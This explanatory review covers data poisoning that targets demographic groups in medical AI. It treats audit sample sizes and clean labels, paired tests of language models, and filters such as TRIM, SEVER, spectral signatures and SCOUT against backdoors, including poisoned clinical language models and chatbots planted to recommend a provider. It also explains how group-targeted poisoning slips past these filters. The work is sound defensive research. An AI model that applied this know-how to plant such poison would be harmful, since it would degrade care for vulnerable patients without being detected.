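Hospitals can't assume the products they buy have been tested this way. AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* describes a 2026 review of AI devices the FDA had cleared by December 2025. Only 2.5% of the devices were linked to a registered prospective trial. Of the studies the reviewers found, 62% were observational studies that used small groups of similar patients, had "limited subgroup analyses" and often excluded vulnerable people.

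## The case for auditing each demographic group

A subgroup audit measures a model's errors separately for each group of patients. Almost by definition, an attack that harms a group raises the error rate within that group. A tester who measures that rate on enough patients, against correct labels, will see the rise even if an average over all patients hides it.

The X-ray attack that Kulkarni and colleagues call "undetectable" supports this argument, because they found the damage with an audit on clean test labels.

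A hospital can also audit a product it has bought, because the tester doesn't need the training data, the model's parameters or any idea of how the poison got in. The audit is useful even if nobody has attacked the model, since it also reveals performance gaps between groups that have other causes.

An audit can still miss the harm if it includes too few patients, relies on labels the attacker has altered, compares the group with the wrong baseline, or checks the wrong groups.

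### How many patients an audit needs

Suppose a model is known to find 90% of the disease in a group, and an attack lowers that to 80%. The number of diseased patients a tester needs from the group is approximately

$$n = \left(\frac{z_\alpha\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + z_\beta\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_0-p_1}\right)^2$$

Here $p_0$ is the old sensitivity (0.9) and $p_1$ the new one (0.8). Setting $z_\alpha$ to 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and setting $z_\beta$ to 0.84 gives the tester an 80% chance of detecting a fall of this size. With these values, the formula gives a sample size of 86.

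All 86 patients must have the disease, because a model can't miss a disease in a healthy patient. If a tenth of the group has the disease, the tester needs about 860 of its members. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) similarly notes that the precision of a comparison between groups depends on the number of diseased patients in the smaller group.

A tester who doesn't know which group to suspect has to check several. With 17 separate groups and a 5% false alarm rate for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 58%. The simplest correction divides the 5% by 17, which raises $z_\alpha$ to 2.97 and the requirement to 151 diseased patients per group. This correction is somewhat too strict when groups overlap, as women and women over 80 do.

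If the tester has no known baseline and compares two groups with each other, both figures have sampling error, so the tester needs 199 diseased patients in each group. The table gives the same calculations for smaller and larger falls.

| Sensitivity falls from 90% to | One group, known baseline | Each of 17 groups, known baseline | Each of two groups compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 316 | 569 | 686 |
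| 80% | 86 | 151 | 199 |
| 70% | 24 | 41 | 62 |

The X-ray study's 50 test images of patients over 80 were too few to reliably detect a 10-point fall, even if all of them had shown pneumonia. Larger collections allow more precise estimates. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) used 22,281 chest X-rays to test a model that detects enlarged hearts. Its sensitivity on the 1,164 images from Black patients was 60%, with a margin of error of 6 points.

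Repeat visits can make a test set look larger than it is. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) includes an audit of a model that predicts whether patients with diabetes will be readmitted to hospital. Its comparison by race uses 43 readmissions from only 38 patients in one group and 31 readmissions from only 24 patients in another. The paper also shows that borderline results are fragile. Across several models and datasets, changing only the numerical settings used to run a model reversed 6 of the 17 pass-or-fail verdicts whose margin of error included the pass mark, but none of the 43 whose margin excluded it.

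Commercial products often have too little test data for an audit. In *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026) calculated how many patients are needed to estimate a tuberculosis detector's sensitivity to within 5 percentage points for each sex. With a sensitivity near 90%, a dataset needs at least 139 male and 139 female patients with tuberculosis. They judged that 14 of 21 published datasets may be too small, including one that had 139 patients with tuberculosis across both sexes.

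Small groups also produce false alarms. Suppose 17 groups each include 86 diseased patients, and the model's true sensitivity is 90% in every group. By chance alone, the lowest-scoring group will have a measured sensitivity of about 84% on average. Marchenko and Somov (2026) found a related problem outside medicine in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, which compared instructions for language models by the score of the worst-served group. When they split the same test examples into ten random groups, the number of significant improvements fell from 17 to none, although the effect size stayed the same.

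A finding of no significant difference is therefore ambiguous. Roy and colleagues list three possible reasons: the disparity is absent, the test covered the wrong features, or the group was too small. A useful audit report would state the smallest drop in performance it could have detected in each group. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) proposes a calculation of this kind and notes that a group of a few people may never yield conclusive evidence, however large the disparity.

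### Why the test labels must be clean

Developers usually set aside part of their data for testing. If the attacker altered the dataset before that split, both parts contain the same kind of false label. The model learns to label sick children as healthy, and the test scores that answer as correct.

In the invented test from the start, 40 of 100 children had pneumonia. Suppose the attacker had relabelled half of those 40, chosen at random, as healthy.

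| | Clean model | Poisoned model |
|---|---|---|
| Errors against the true labels (of 100) | 10 | 30 |
| Errors against the poisoned labels (of 100) | 24 | 22 |
| Missed cases, true labels | 6 of 40 (15%) | 28 of 40 (70%) |
| Missed cases, poisoned labels | 3 of 20 (15%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |

The poisoned model makes slightly fewer total errors than the clean one when both are scored against the poisoned labels. Most of the clean model's apparent errors are cases in which it correctly identified a sick child.

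The share of missed cases can still be estimated correctly from the poisoned labels. The attacker flipped labels at random, so the 20 children still recorded as sick are a fair sample of all 40. An audit of false negatives can therefore detect a crude attack without clean labels, though with half as many patients to count. The audit fails if the attacker relabels every sick child, because no recorded cases remain. It also fails if the relabelled cases differ from the rest, for instance by having fainter signs of disease.

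False labels can do further damage when developers use them to choose the decision threshold. Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, trained models to recognise dense breast tissue on mammograms. They relabelled 30% of patients in one category of dense tissue as not dense, but only for images from one manufacturer's scanners. They then set each threshold so that the model flagged 10% of the images recorded as not dense.

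When researchers mislabelled dense images from the scanner brand that supplied 89% of the images, the model still found 89.8% of that brand's dense cases if the threshold was set using clean validation labels. With mislabelled validation data, it found only 51.8%, because the mislabelled dense images had high scores and looked like false alarms, so the threshold rose to exclude them. Clean validation labels helped much less for the two smaller brands. With clean labels, the model found 75.0% of dense cases for one brand and 78.0% for the other. Without them, it found 72.8% and 72.6%. Before the mislabelling, it had found over 91% for both. The threshold depended mainly on the largest brand, so it didn't suit the smaller ones even when the validation labels were clean. The researchers could measure these effects because they kept a clean test set. The groups in this study were scanner brands,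 but the same arithmetic would apply to demographic groups.

Bad labels can also exaggerate a disparity. In *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* (Parikh, Das and Feragen, 2025), a model outlined breast tumours on MRI scans less accurately for patients aged 40 or under than for those aged 55 or over. On a scale where 1 is perfect overlap, the gap was 0.040 when measured against outlines drawn by experts and 0.056, or 40% larger, when measured against outlines drawn by software. A hospital that audits its model against poor labels could therefore investigate an attack that never happened.

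Statistics alone can't settle whether a dataset's labels are fair. Jones and Glocker point out that the same data always fit opposing accounts of how they arose. If one group has fewer recorded diagnoses, its members may be healthier, or someone may have left out their diagnoses. In *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026) look for suspicious labels by training models on part of the data and finding where their confident predictions disagree with the labels on the rest. They caution that the results are proxy estimates, which can also reflect the model's own systematic errors. The method may struggle to detect consistent poisoning, since a model that has learned the false labels will agree with them.

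The hospital therefore needs labels from a source the attacker couldn't reach, such as later test results or radiologists who reread the images without seeing the recorded labels. The radiologists also need to review images recorded as "no finding", because the altered cases are among them. If a tenth of a group has the disease, finding 86 cases means reading about 860 images, which is a lot of work for one group but far less than checking a training set of 18,500 images.

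### Comparing a group with its own baseline

Many audits look for gaps between groups, which can miss an attack on a group that the clean model served better than average. Suppose a clean model misses 10% of pneumonia in children and 20% across all patients. An attack that doubles the children's rate to 20% closes the gap, and an audit that looks only for gaps would count this as an improvement in fairness.

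Kulkarni and colleagues found such a crossover in their results. When they flipped half of the pneumonia labels for patients aged up to 20, the false negative rate for these patients was still 4 percentage points below the overall rate. When they flipped 75% of the labels, it was 5 points above. If the rate changes smoothly, the two rates must have been equal at some share between 50% and 75%. For female patients, the false omission rate went from 0.5 points below the overall rate to 0.8 points above it as the share of flipped labels rose from 25% to 75%.

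When 75% of the young patients' labels were flipped, their false negative rate was significantly higher than with the unpoisoned model, but the gap between their rate and the overall rate was not statistically significant. This is partly because the researchers used a more sensitive paired test for changes within a group. Even so, a hospital that looked only for gaps between groups could have passed a model that missed significantly more pneumonia in young patients than the unpoisoned model did.

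The remedy is to compare the group with its own baseline, ideally by running a trusted earlier version of the model on the same patients. Suppose the two versions differ only on 10% of the group's diseased patients, whom the old version found and the new one misses. Testing about 77 diseased patients then gives an 80% chance of detecting the drop. If the new version instead misses 15% whom the old one found but finds 5% whom the old one missed, the detection rate still falls by 10 percentage points, but the tester needs about 155 diseased patients for the same chance of noticing.

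The earlier version is a useful baseline only if it was not poisoned. If the vendor trained both versions on the same poisoned records, both versions will make the same mistakes and the comparison will show no change. A figure from an old report is an even weaker baseline, because the hospital's patients or equipment may have changed.

A model that someone else trained on separate data is less likely to contain the same poison, but separately trained models also differ for many reasons besides poisoning. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) looks for patient groups in which clinical models disagree. In the paper's application, only the broad group of cardiac patients had both a strong signal and enough patients, and estimates for smaller cardiac groups were uncertain. The paper stresses that this comparison can't establish which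 model is wrong.

Hospitals could also track the results for each group over time and set an alarm for sudden changes. Roy and colleagues tested this on simulated patients by tracking the gap between groups. False alarms and missed changes depended more on the sample of simulated patients than on the disease, so an alarm setting tuned on one set of patients did not transfer to another. They call this work an initial probe. A hospital would at least have to tune the alarm on its own patients.

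### Choosing the groups

An audit can only separate patients by recorded traits. Hospitals usually know their patients' age and sex, but published tests often leave them out. Walston and colleagues reviewed 545 studies of 252 commercial radiology products. Of the studies, 392 gave the number of patients by sex, age or race, but only 77 of those also gave results for the same groups, and only eight did both for race or ethnicity. Newer studies were no more likely than older ones to report results by group.

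Public records from regulators have similar gaps. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found that, of the summaries for 168 devices authorised in 2024, 43.5% reported patients' sex and 15.5% their race or ethnicity. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that 95.5% of the devices it reviewed had no reported demographic details for the patients in their tests. In Japan, *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* found no approved product with results by age, sex or ethnicity. Research papers report demographics somewhat more often. *Multi-Year Analysis of Demographic Reporting in Ophthalmology Artificial Intelligence Studies* found that 58.6% of AI studies in highly cited eye journals from 2020 to 2023 reported sex or gender, and 35.8% reported race,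 ethnicity or ancestry.

Without results by group, a buyer cannot rule out that a product performs very poorly for one group. Walston and colleagues calculate that for Lunit Insight CXR, the product with the most studies in their review, an average sensitivity of 84% is compatible with a sensitivity as low as 66% for women, who made up 47% of patients on average. For a group that makes up 14% of patients, sensitivity could be zero. These figures are mathematical limits, not estimates. About half of the studies of this product did report results for some groups.

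A defender may still be able to audit medical images by group when demographic data are missing. Jones and Glocker's experiments suggest that an attack on a group works best when the group is easy to recognise from the image. In that case, the defender can train a separate network to recognise the trait and use its guesses to divide the test set. The defender needs some images with the trait recorded and a reason to check that trait, and some hospitals may object to software that guesses a patient's race.

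Broad categories can hide harm much as an overall average does. *When Symptoms Are Not Enough* (Zhu, Korhummel and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on psychiatric interviews with 555 people. It had too few participants from smaller racial groups to report them separately, so it used only "White" and "Non-White". Suppose an attack lowers sensitivity by 20 points for one ethnic group that supplies a quarter of the diseased "Non-White" patients. Sensitivity for the combined category then falls by only 5 points. By the table above, a tester would need about 24 diseased patients to detect the fall in the group itself, but 316 to detect it in the combined category. A test set with 24 diseased patients from the group would have only 96 in the combined category.

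Checking combinations of traits avoids this dilution but leaves fewer patients in each group. Two sexes, five age bands and five ethnic categories make 50 groups. Correcting for 50 tests instead of 17 raises the requirement only from 151 to 176 diseased patients per group, but the audit then needs 8,800 in total, even if they are divided evenly among the groups. A hospital that can't find that many could choose a few combinations in advance, at the risk of leaving out the one the attacker targeted.

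The relevant group may not be a demographic one. Mahamadou, Gichoya and Trotsyuk (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness Beyond Legally Protected Groups and When Group Labels Are Unknown*, reviewed 73 studies of fairness in healthcare AI. Of these, 90% defined groups by demographic traits, 19% by socioeconomic ones such as insurance, and 14% by clinical ones. Sex appeared in 67% of the studies and age in only 36%, although in the X-ray study the youngest patients fell furthest behind of any age band. Their interviews with patients, clinicians and developers about three AI tools at Stanford identified eleven further groups at risk, mostly defined by socioeconomic or clinical circumstances. Interviews like these cost little and could add plausible targets to an audit, but they rely on people's ideas of who is vulnerable, and an attacker may choose a different group.

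### Searching for failing groups automatically

Subgroup discovery tries to find badly served patients without a preset list of traits to check. Bissoto and colleagues applied it to the model for enlarged hearts. A general image model turned each X-ray into a list of numbers, and a clustering algorithm grouped the X-rays by these numbers and the heart model's predictions. The researchers then measured performance in each of the 15 groups.

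| | Groups from recorded data | Discovered groups |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80–94% | 61–92% |
| Sensitivity | 39–60% | 10–98% |
| AUROC | 0.82–0.88 | 0.67–0.89 |

The wider ranges suggest that discovery reveals failures that recorded traits miss, although part of the difference comes from the method itself. The algorithm uses the model's predictions to form the groups, so it tends to group together images that the model labels as diseased. Such a group will almost automatically have high sensitivity and many false alarms. The least accurate group fit this pattern, with a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity (the share of healthy patients correctly cleared) of 2%.

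The larger problem for detecting group-targeted poisoning is that the discovered groups mostly reflected how the X-ray was taken, such as from the front or the side, and objects in the picture, such as tubes, rather than kinds of patient. Sex had a mild influence on five of the 15 groups, and only one ethnic category was significantly associated with any group. The groups in an earlier study, *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2025), also did not match sex, age or ethnicity. The method in that study did find failures that the researchers had created by adding artificial marks to X-rays, which is encouraging for detecting visible artefacts, but an attack on women adds no such marks to the image.

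Neither study used a poisoned model. Poisoning might make a demographic group stand out more clearly, because the model would treat its members differently from other patients with similar signs of disease. Nobody has tested this. The search would also still need clean labels to show that the unusual predictions were wrong.

Discovery can also repeat the mistake of comparing a group with the average. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) defines a failing group as one whose error exceeds the population's by a set margin. That definition misses a group whose error was below average until poisoning raised it to the average. When a search does find a failing group, staff may not be able to tell what its patients have in common. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) warns that such groups may be "clinically opaque". In the enlarged-heart study, the recorded data did not explain one of the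 15 groups at all and only partly explained several others.

Records with named fields are easier to search, because the result can be a readable rule such as "women over 70". *FairTree* (2026) uses simulations to test a method for such data. With 500 cases, one version of its test reliably detected a disparity even when the minority made up only 20% of them, while another version rarely detected one, whatever the minority's share. A good search method can therefore work with fewer patients, but it still needs enough of them to detect a disparity.

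### Paired patients for language models

Paired tests change only the patient's group and compare the model's answers. The tester can write as many cases about a rare group as needed, so the tests don't depend on finding enough patients. The answers should match when the patient's group has no bearing on the right decision.

The method also reduces the baseline problem. Real patient groups differ in how sick they are, so a clean model may perform better for one than for another. Both cases in a pair have the same illness, so the expected difference is zero. The crossover returns only if the clean model already favoured the targeted group, because a small attack would then cancel that advantage and leave the answers equal.

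*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* is a careful recent example. Its main study tested 17 models in 24 configurations on six cases of acute pain and 50 cases written by clinicians. Each patient appeared in eight versions, one for each combination of four races and two sexes. The models rated each patient's pain and made decisions about opioids. After correction for multiple testing, none of the 1,386 comparisons with the White male patient was significant. Any differences in the pain ratings were less than one point on a ten-point scale.

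The results for opioids were less precise. A smaller study in the same paper, with four models and six cases, could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points. A study with that precision would probably detect a planted bias as large as the 39-point difference between Asian and other patients in Wang and colleagues' model, but it might miss one half that size.

Language models also change their answers when nothing in the question has changed. The pain study cites an experiment in which a clinical model chose a different action in 8.7% of repeated runs, rising to 17.9% for questions about controlled drugs. If 15% of answers change when the tester swaps the patient's sex and 9% change on a repeat, the swap explains at most a modest part of the 15%. *EQUITRIAGE* includes a repeat control, but only for 500 cases and one of its models. The direction of the changes also matters, because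 random changes should move patients up and down in priority about equally often, while an attack would mostly push one group down.

#### What the pairs leave out

The tester has to choose how to signal the group. A poisoned model might respond to a dialect or a first name but not to the words "Black woman", and safety training may make a model more careful when a question states the patient's race. The pain study therefore also tested names alone, using two for each group so that the result would not depend on the associations of a single name. It found no significant difference there either. It also cites a much larger experiment, with 14.8 million prompts, in which different signals for the same group led to different and sometimes opposite conclusions about bias.

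Changing more than one signal at once makes it harder to identify which one affected the model's answer. The main pairs in *EQUITRIAGE* change both the patient's gender and first name, so the study also includes a version that changes only the gender. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) starts with a case that gives no social details and adds one phrase at a time, such as a need for an interpreter. Comparing each version with this neutral case shows which ones the model treats differently, whereas comparing men with women shows only that the two differ. But adding any phrase may change an answer, so the tester should also add a harmless one for comparison.

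Most paired tests compare a final decision, such as a dose or a priority level, so they would miss an attack that leaves the decision unchanged but makes the explanation vaguer or less helpful. *MEDEQUALQA* (Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compares the model's reasoning instead. It measures how similar in meaning the explanations are across about 69,000 items that differ only in whether the patient is "he", "she" or "they". A low score identifies pairs worth checking, but it doesn't show which explanation is worse.

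A fixed set of cases also covers only the illnesses and wording it contains. The 56 cases in the pain study would reveal little about an attack on the treatment of women's heart disease. Wording can matter too. *Breaking the Benchmark* (Eskandari Miandoab, Kamruzzaman and colleagues, 2025) tested models on rewritten questions from a well-known test of stereotypes, in which the right response is to say that the information is insufficient. The models gave more stereotyped answers to the new versions, and performed up to 14% worse on less-studied traits such as age and disability than on race and gender. The size of the effect is uncertain, because two human checkers agreed with the automatic screening of the new questions in only 71% to 89% of cases. Still, a model that passes a published bias test may have learned the test's format, so a hospital would do better to write some of its own pairs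 and keep them private.

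## The case for screening the data and comparing models

Unlike a subgroup audit, data screening and model comparison don't, at least in principle, need someone to choose which groups to check. To change a model's answers, poisoned records have to shift its parameters away from where the clean records would leave them. That shift may leave a trace in the records or in the finished model's behaviour, and software can look for it without knowing which group was targeted. Most filters of this kind also need no demographic data or clean reference set. They can identify suspicious records, which an audit can't do, so staff can remove those records and ask who supplied them.

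### Four filters for training data

Jagielski and colleagues tested four well-known filters against group-targeted poisoning. TRIM and SEVER were designed to stop attacks that lower accuracy for everyone, while activation clustering and spectral signatures were designed for backdoors.

TRIM removes the records that the model fits worst. A record's loss measures how far the model's answer is from the recorded one, and a false answer should have a high loss if most similar records are correct. *Manipulating Machine Learning* (2018) introduced the method for linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of a patient's data. The defender first has to say how many records, $n$, are clean. TRIM trains on $n$ records picked at random, computes the loss of every record, keeps the $n$ with the lowest loss and trains again, until the result stops changing. It is looking for the solution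 to

$$\min_{\theta,\,I}\; L(D^{I}, \theta) \quad \text{with } |I| = n$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $I$ for the set of records it keeps and $L$ for the loss on those records.

One test used records of patients taking warfarin, a blood thinner. In one type of linear model, adding one poisoned record for every five clean ones changed the recommended dose by at least 139% for half the patients. With the TRIM defense, the average error stayed within 1% of the unpoisoned model's. Older outlier filters did much worse because the poisoned records resembled ordinary ones.

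TRIM's guarantee also concerns the average patient. Suppose an attacker adds $\alpha n$ poisoned records to $n$ clean ones. The paper proves that the best solution to the problem above has an error at most $1 + \alpha/(1-\alpha)$ times the clean model's, but only on some $(1-\alpha)n$ of the clean records. If $\alpha$ is 0.05, the error rises by at most 5.3% on 95% of the clean records. The theorem does not bound the error on the other 5%, which could all come from one group of patients.

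TRIM also depends on a good estimate of how much of the data is poisoned. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020) tested it with estimates from 0 to 10%. The model's error increased when the estimate was too low, because poison stayed in the data, and when it was too high, because TRIM removed clean records that the model needed.

SEVER, introduced by Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Sever*, examines each record's gradient, which describes how that record would change the model's parameters. Poison with a large effect should have large gradients that point in a shared direction. After training, SEVER subtracts the average gradient $\bar g$ from each record's gradient $g_i$ and finds the direction $v$ in which the results vary most. It gives each record the score

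$$\tau_i = \big((g_i - \bar g)\cdot v\big)^2$$

then removes some of the highest scorers and retrains, until the gradients no longer vary unusually. With 1% poison in the data for a spam detector, the error was 7.4%, compared with 13.4% to 20.5% for other filters and 3% without poison. The method's guarantee assumes that extreme gradients are rare among the clean records, which may not hold if a small group of patients has unusual records.

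Diakonikolas and colleagues also point out that loss-based filters can miss poisoned records, because these records often have a lower loss than clean ones once a model has adapted to a coordinated attack.

Activation clustering looks for poison in a network's activations, the numbers in its last hidden layer. A network may give a real speed-limit sign and a stop sign with a planted sticker the same label for different reasons, and Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, expected their activations to differ as a result. Their method takes all the training examples with one label and sorts their activations into two clusters. It splits clean data in two as well, so the defender needs a rule for deciding whether either cluster is poison. The simplest rule is to suspect a cluster much smaller than the other. A slower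 but more reliable rule is to retrain the model without a cluster and check whether the new model gives the removed examples their recorded label.

The clustering separated poisoned from clean examples almost perfectly when the triggers were planted in handwritten digits, traffic signs and film reviews. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) warns that the method works less well for subtle triggers, such as a single altered pixel.

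Spectral signatures use almost the same calculation as SEVER, but apply it to the network's internal representation of each example instead of its gradient. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, planted a backdoor with 250 poisoned photographs, 5% of one class. After filtering and retraining, the model misclassified images with the trigger at a rate within 1% of a clean model's. They prove that the method can separate poisoned from clean examples if

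$$\lVert \mu_{\text{clean}} - \mu_{\text{pois}} \rVert^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

Here the two $\mu$ are the average representations of clean and poisoned examples, $\sigma^2$ is an upper limit on the variance of either kind in any direction, and $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share of the class. For the proof to apply, the averages must be at least about $11\sigma$ apart if 5% of the class is poisoned, and about $24\sigma$ apart if 1% is. The method may still work at smaller distances.

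A trigger can create a large distance because every poisoned example contains it. *SCRUB-FL* (2026), which still uses spectral signatures, describes this shared feature as the core of the method. Group-targeted poisoning adds no such feature. A mislabelled X-ray of a sick child has the features of a child's X-ray, but so does every correctly labelled X-ray of a child.

### How the filters did against group-targeted attacks

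Jagielski and colleagues ran the filters on their face and film-review models. Their attacks targeted clusters found by an algorithm rather than named demographic groups, although some of the face clusters came close to matching a demographic group. For example, one consisted mostly of older white men.

TRIM and SEVER were given the exact number of poisoned examples to look for, which a hospital would not know. The table shows the average target damage in four of the worst-hit face clusters at each level of poisoning.

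| Poisoned images per cluster member | No filter | TRIM | SEVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.18 |

Both filters helped on average, but the results varied widely between clusters. At the highest level of poisoning, TRIM reduced the damage from 0.48 to zero in one cluster but increased it from 0.24 to 0.26 in another. TRIM made no difference in two of the 12 attacks. SEVER reduced the damage in 11 attacks and increased it from 0.12 to 0.13 in the other. Increases this small may be due to chance, so the evidence that the filters do harm is weaker than the evidence that a defender can't count on them to protect a particular group. On film reviews, TRIM did not help the smaller model and reduced the damage in the larger one by only about 8%.

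The backdoor filters did worse. This table covers the worst-hit cluster for each model.

| Data and filter | Poison found | Training set removed | Target damage, before / after | Collateral damage after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, activation clustering | 100% | 25.7% | 0.222 / 0.188 | 0.038 |
| Faces, spectral signatures | 45.0% | 15% | 0.222 / 0.290 | 0.015 |
| Film reviews, activation clustering | 44.7% | 31.1% | 0.506 / 0.477 | 0.013 |
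| Film reviews, spectral signatures | 13.3% | 15% | 0.506 / 0.517 | 0.006 |

On film reviews, spectral signatures removed 15% of the data but only 13.3% of the poisoned reviews, about as many as deleting reviews at random would have removed.

Activation clustering removed every poisoned face but barely reduced the damage, from 0.222 to 0.188. The targeted cluster probably had only about 35 test images, so that improvement amounts to about one face. To catch about 40 poisoned images in a training set of about 7,000, the filter removed roughly 1,800 images, including about a quarter of the clean ones. Since no poison was left, the remaining damage probably came mostly from the loss of clean images, which is also how Jagielski and colleagues explain it.

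A hospital could still use this result by having experts check the records the filter flags. Deleting them all would be a mistake. If the filter flags a quarter of the data and that quarter contains all the poison, experts have three quarters fewer records to check. But a hospital would not know that the filter had caught everything, and on film reviews the same method missed more than half of the poison.

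### Why a filter can discard the wrong records

Jagielski and colleagues use an artificial dataset to illustrate one way that TRIM can fail. The dataset has three groups, each with 20 correct records, and the attacker adds 30 false records to one group. TRIM then identifies that group's correct records as the attack and removes them, which makes the damage worse.

The loss shows why. Suppose the model can't tell the false records in a group from the correct ones. If it learns each group separately, it will give the false answer a probability of 30/50, or 0.6, and the correct answer 0.4. With the usual loss for classifiers, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the recorded answer, the losses are

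$$-\ln 0.4 \approx 0.92 \ \text{ for a correct record,} \qquad -\ln 0.6 \approx 0.51 \ \text{ for a false one.}$$

TRIM removes the records with the highest loss, so it discards the 20 correct records first. If the attacker had added only 10 false records, the loss would be 0.41 for a correct record and 1.10 for a false one, and TRIM would remove the false records first. In this simple model, TRIM first removes the records with whichever answer is less common within the group.

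The face model was less predictable. TRIM worked best when there were two poisoned images for every member of the cluster. The model probably also learned from similar faces outside the cluster, whose correct labels counteracted the false ones.

A minority's correct records can look suspicious even without an attack. A model trained mostly on adults may fit children's X-rays poorly, which gives those records a higher loss. Suppose a clean dataset contains 9,400 adult records and 600 child records, and a child's record is four times as likely as an adult's to be among those with the highest loss. If the defender wrongly expects 300 poisoned records, TRIM will remove about 61 child records and 239 adult records. That is about 10% of the children's data but only 2.5% of the adults'.

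Clustering can fail in a similar way. Chen and colleagues tested their method on a class with natural variety by combining the digits 7, 8 and 9 under one label. It still separated the poisoned data almost perfectly. They suggest this is because training did not reward the network for distinguishing those digits once they shared a label. A group-targeted attack does reward the network for distinguishing groups, because the false labels make group membership useful for predicting the label. Activations for the "no finding" label may then divide into children and adults, with healthy children and mislabelled sick ones in the same cluster.

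Both rules for judging clusters could then wrongly flag the healthy children's images as poisoned. In Chen and colleagues' tests, clean classes split no more unevenly than 70 to 30, so a cluster with 6% of the images would look poisoned. Retraining might not help, because removing all the "no finding" children would leave only children labelled as having pneumonia in the training data. The new model might therefore diagnose pneumonia in most of the removed children, including healthy ones, and the rule would treat the whole cluster as falsely labelled. Nobody has tested this on medical images.

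### A limit on automatic defences

Jagielski and colleagues proved, under strict assumptions, that no automatic method can protect every group. They assume that the $k$ groups don't overlap and that the learner has access to each record's group. The learner gives everyone in a group the same answer, choosing whichever of two options produces fewer errors on that group's training labels. It has no outside information about which labels are true.

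Let $D$ be a clean training set of $n$ records, $D_p$ the poison and $A(D)$ the model that learner $A$ produces from $D$. The theorem says that for any such $D$ there is a $D_p$ with

$$|D_p| \le \frac{n}{k} \quad\text{and}\quad \Pr\big[A(D \cup D_p) = A(D)\big] < \tfrac12$$

for every learner of this kind.

The proof constructs the attack. The attacker picks the group with the fewest records, which has at most $n/k$, and adds a copy of each record with the opposite label. The two labels are then tied in that group, and one more false record would break the tie in the attacker's favour. The data would look the same if the copies were true and the originals false, so no analysis of the data can determine which are false.

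When the groups differ in size, the attack can succeed with far fewer than $n/k$ poisoned records. If the smallest group makes up a share $w$ of the population, fewer than $2wn$ poisoned records are enough with probability at least $1 - e^{-wn/2}$.

Jagielski and colleagues give the example of 1,000 records from five groups, the smallest of which makes up 1% of the population. The first limit is 200 poisoned records (1,000/5). The second limit is 20, which is enough with a probability of 99.3% because the smallest group will usually have about 10 records and very rarely more than 20.

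Suppose this group has exactly 10 records, all correctly labelled as sick, and the attacker adds 11 with the same features labelled as healthy. Because the healthy labels are now the majority, the learner classifies the whole group as healthy, while its predictions for the other four groups stay the same. If the defender uses TRIM and sets it to remove 11 records, which is the correct number, TRIM will remove the 10 correctly labelled records first.

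A few independent diagnoses would resolve the ambiguity, because the theorem assumes one right answer for the whole group. Re-examining one patient would be enough if the doctor were certain of the result. If each re-examination were right 90% of the time, the majority of three would be right 97% of the time. Real groups contain both sick and healthy people, so a hospital would need far more cases, as in the audit calculations. These cases would form the annotated validation set that Jagielski and colleagues propose as a solution. But the defender would have to know which groups to check, which gives up the main advantage of screening.

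The theorem does not rule out catching an attack smaller than the one in its proof, which needs about as many false records as the group has true ones. That may be 10 records for a rare group, but it would be thousands for women in a large X-ray collection. The theorem's assumptions fit some simple methods, such as classifying a patient by the most similar past cases, but for neural networks they are only a conjecture supported by some experiments. In Jagielski and colleagues' own attacks, no cluster's accuracy fell to zero, even with two poisoned examples per member.

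### Screening medical text by the influence of words

A more recent filter, *SCOUT* (Afane, Satyam and colleagues, 2025), looks for words that have too much influence on a diagnosis. It was designed for backdoors triggered by ordinary medical terms, which filters that search for odd language tend to miss.

The method first trains a temporary model on part of the data. For each word $w$ in a record $x$ with the label $c$, it measures

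$$S(w, x, c) = f_c(x) - f_c(x \text{ without } w)$$

where $f_c$ is the model's score for that label. It averages this influence over all records that have the label and contain the word. It then flags the words with the highest averages, removes every record with that label in which one of them appears, and trains the final model on the rest. The extra work adds 19% to 32% to the training time.

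In one test, small language models read a description of symptoms and chose one of 22 conditions. The attacker had poisoned 5% to 10% of the data so that a common symptom word would lead to a diagnosis related to high blood pressure.

| Model | Attack success without filter | Attack success with SCOUT | Accuracy on ordinary cases, without / with SCOUT |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 94.2% | 31.4% | 78.8% / 93.9% |
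| RoBERTa-tiny | 68.8% | 28.4% | 88.4% / 86.2% |
| MobileBERT | 95.8% | 24.6% | 80.6% / 79.5% |

The filter greatly weakened the attack, but a quarter to a third of the descriptions with the trigger still produced the attacker's diagnosis. The 15-point rise in DistilBERT's accuracy is out of line with the other results, so that row should be treated with caution. Two older filters did slightly better than SCOUT on RoBERTa-tiny. In another test, seven chatbots had learned to recommend a particular medical provider when asked certain health questions. SCOUT reduced the attack's success rate from 31–100% to 0–52%.

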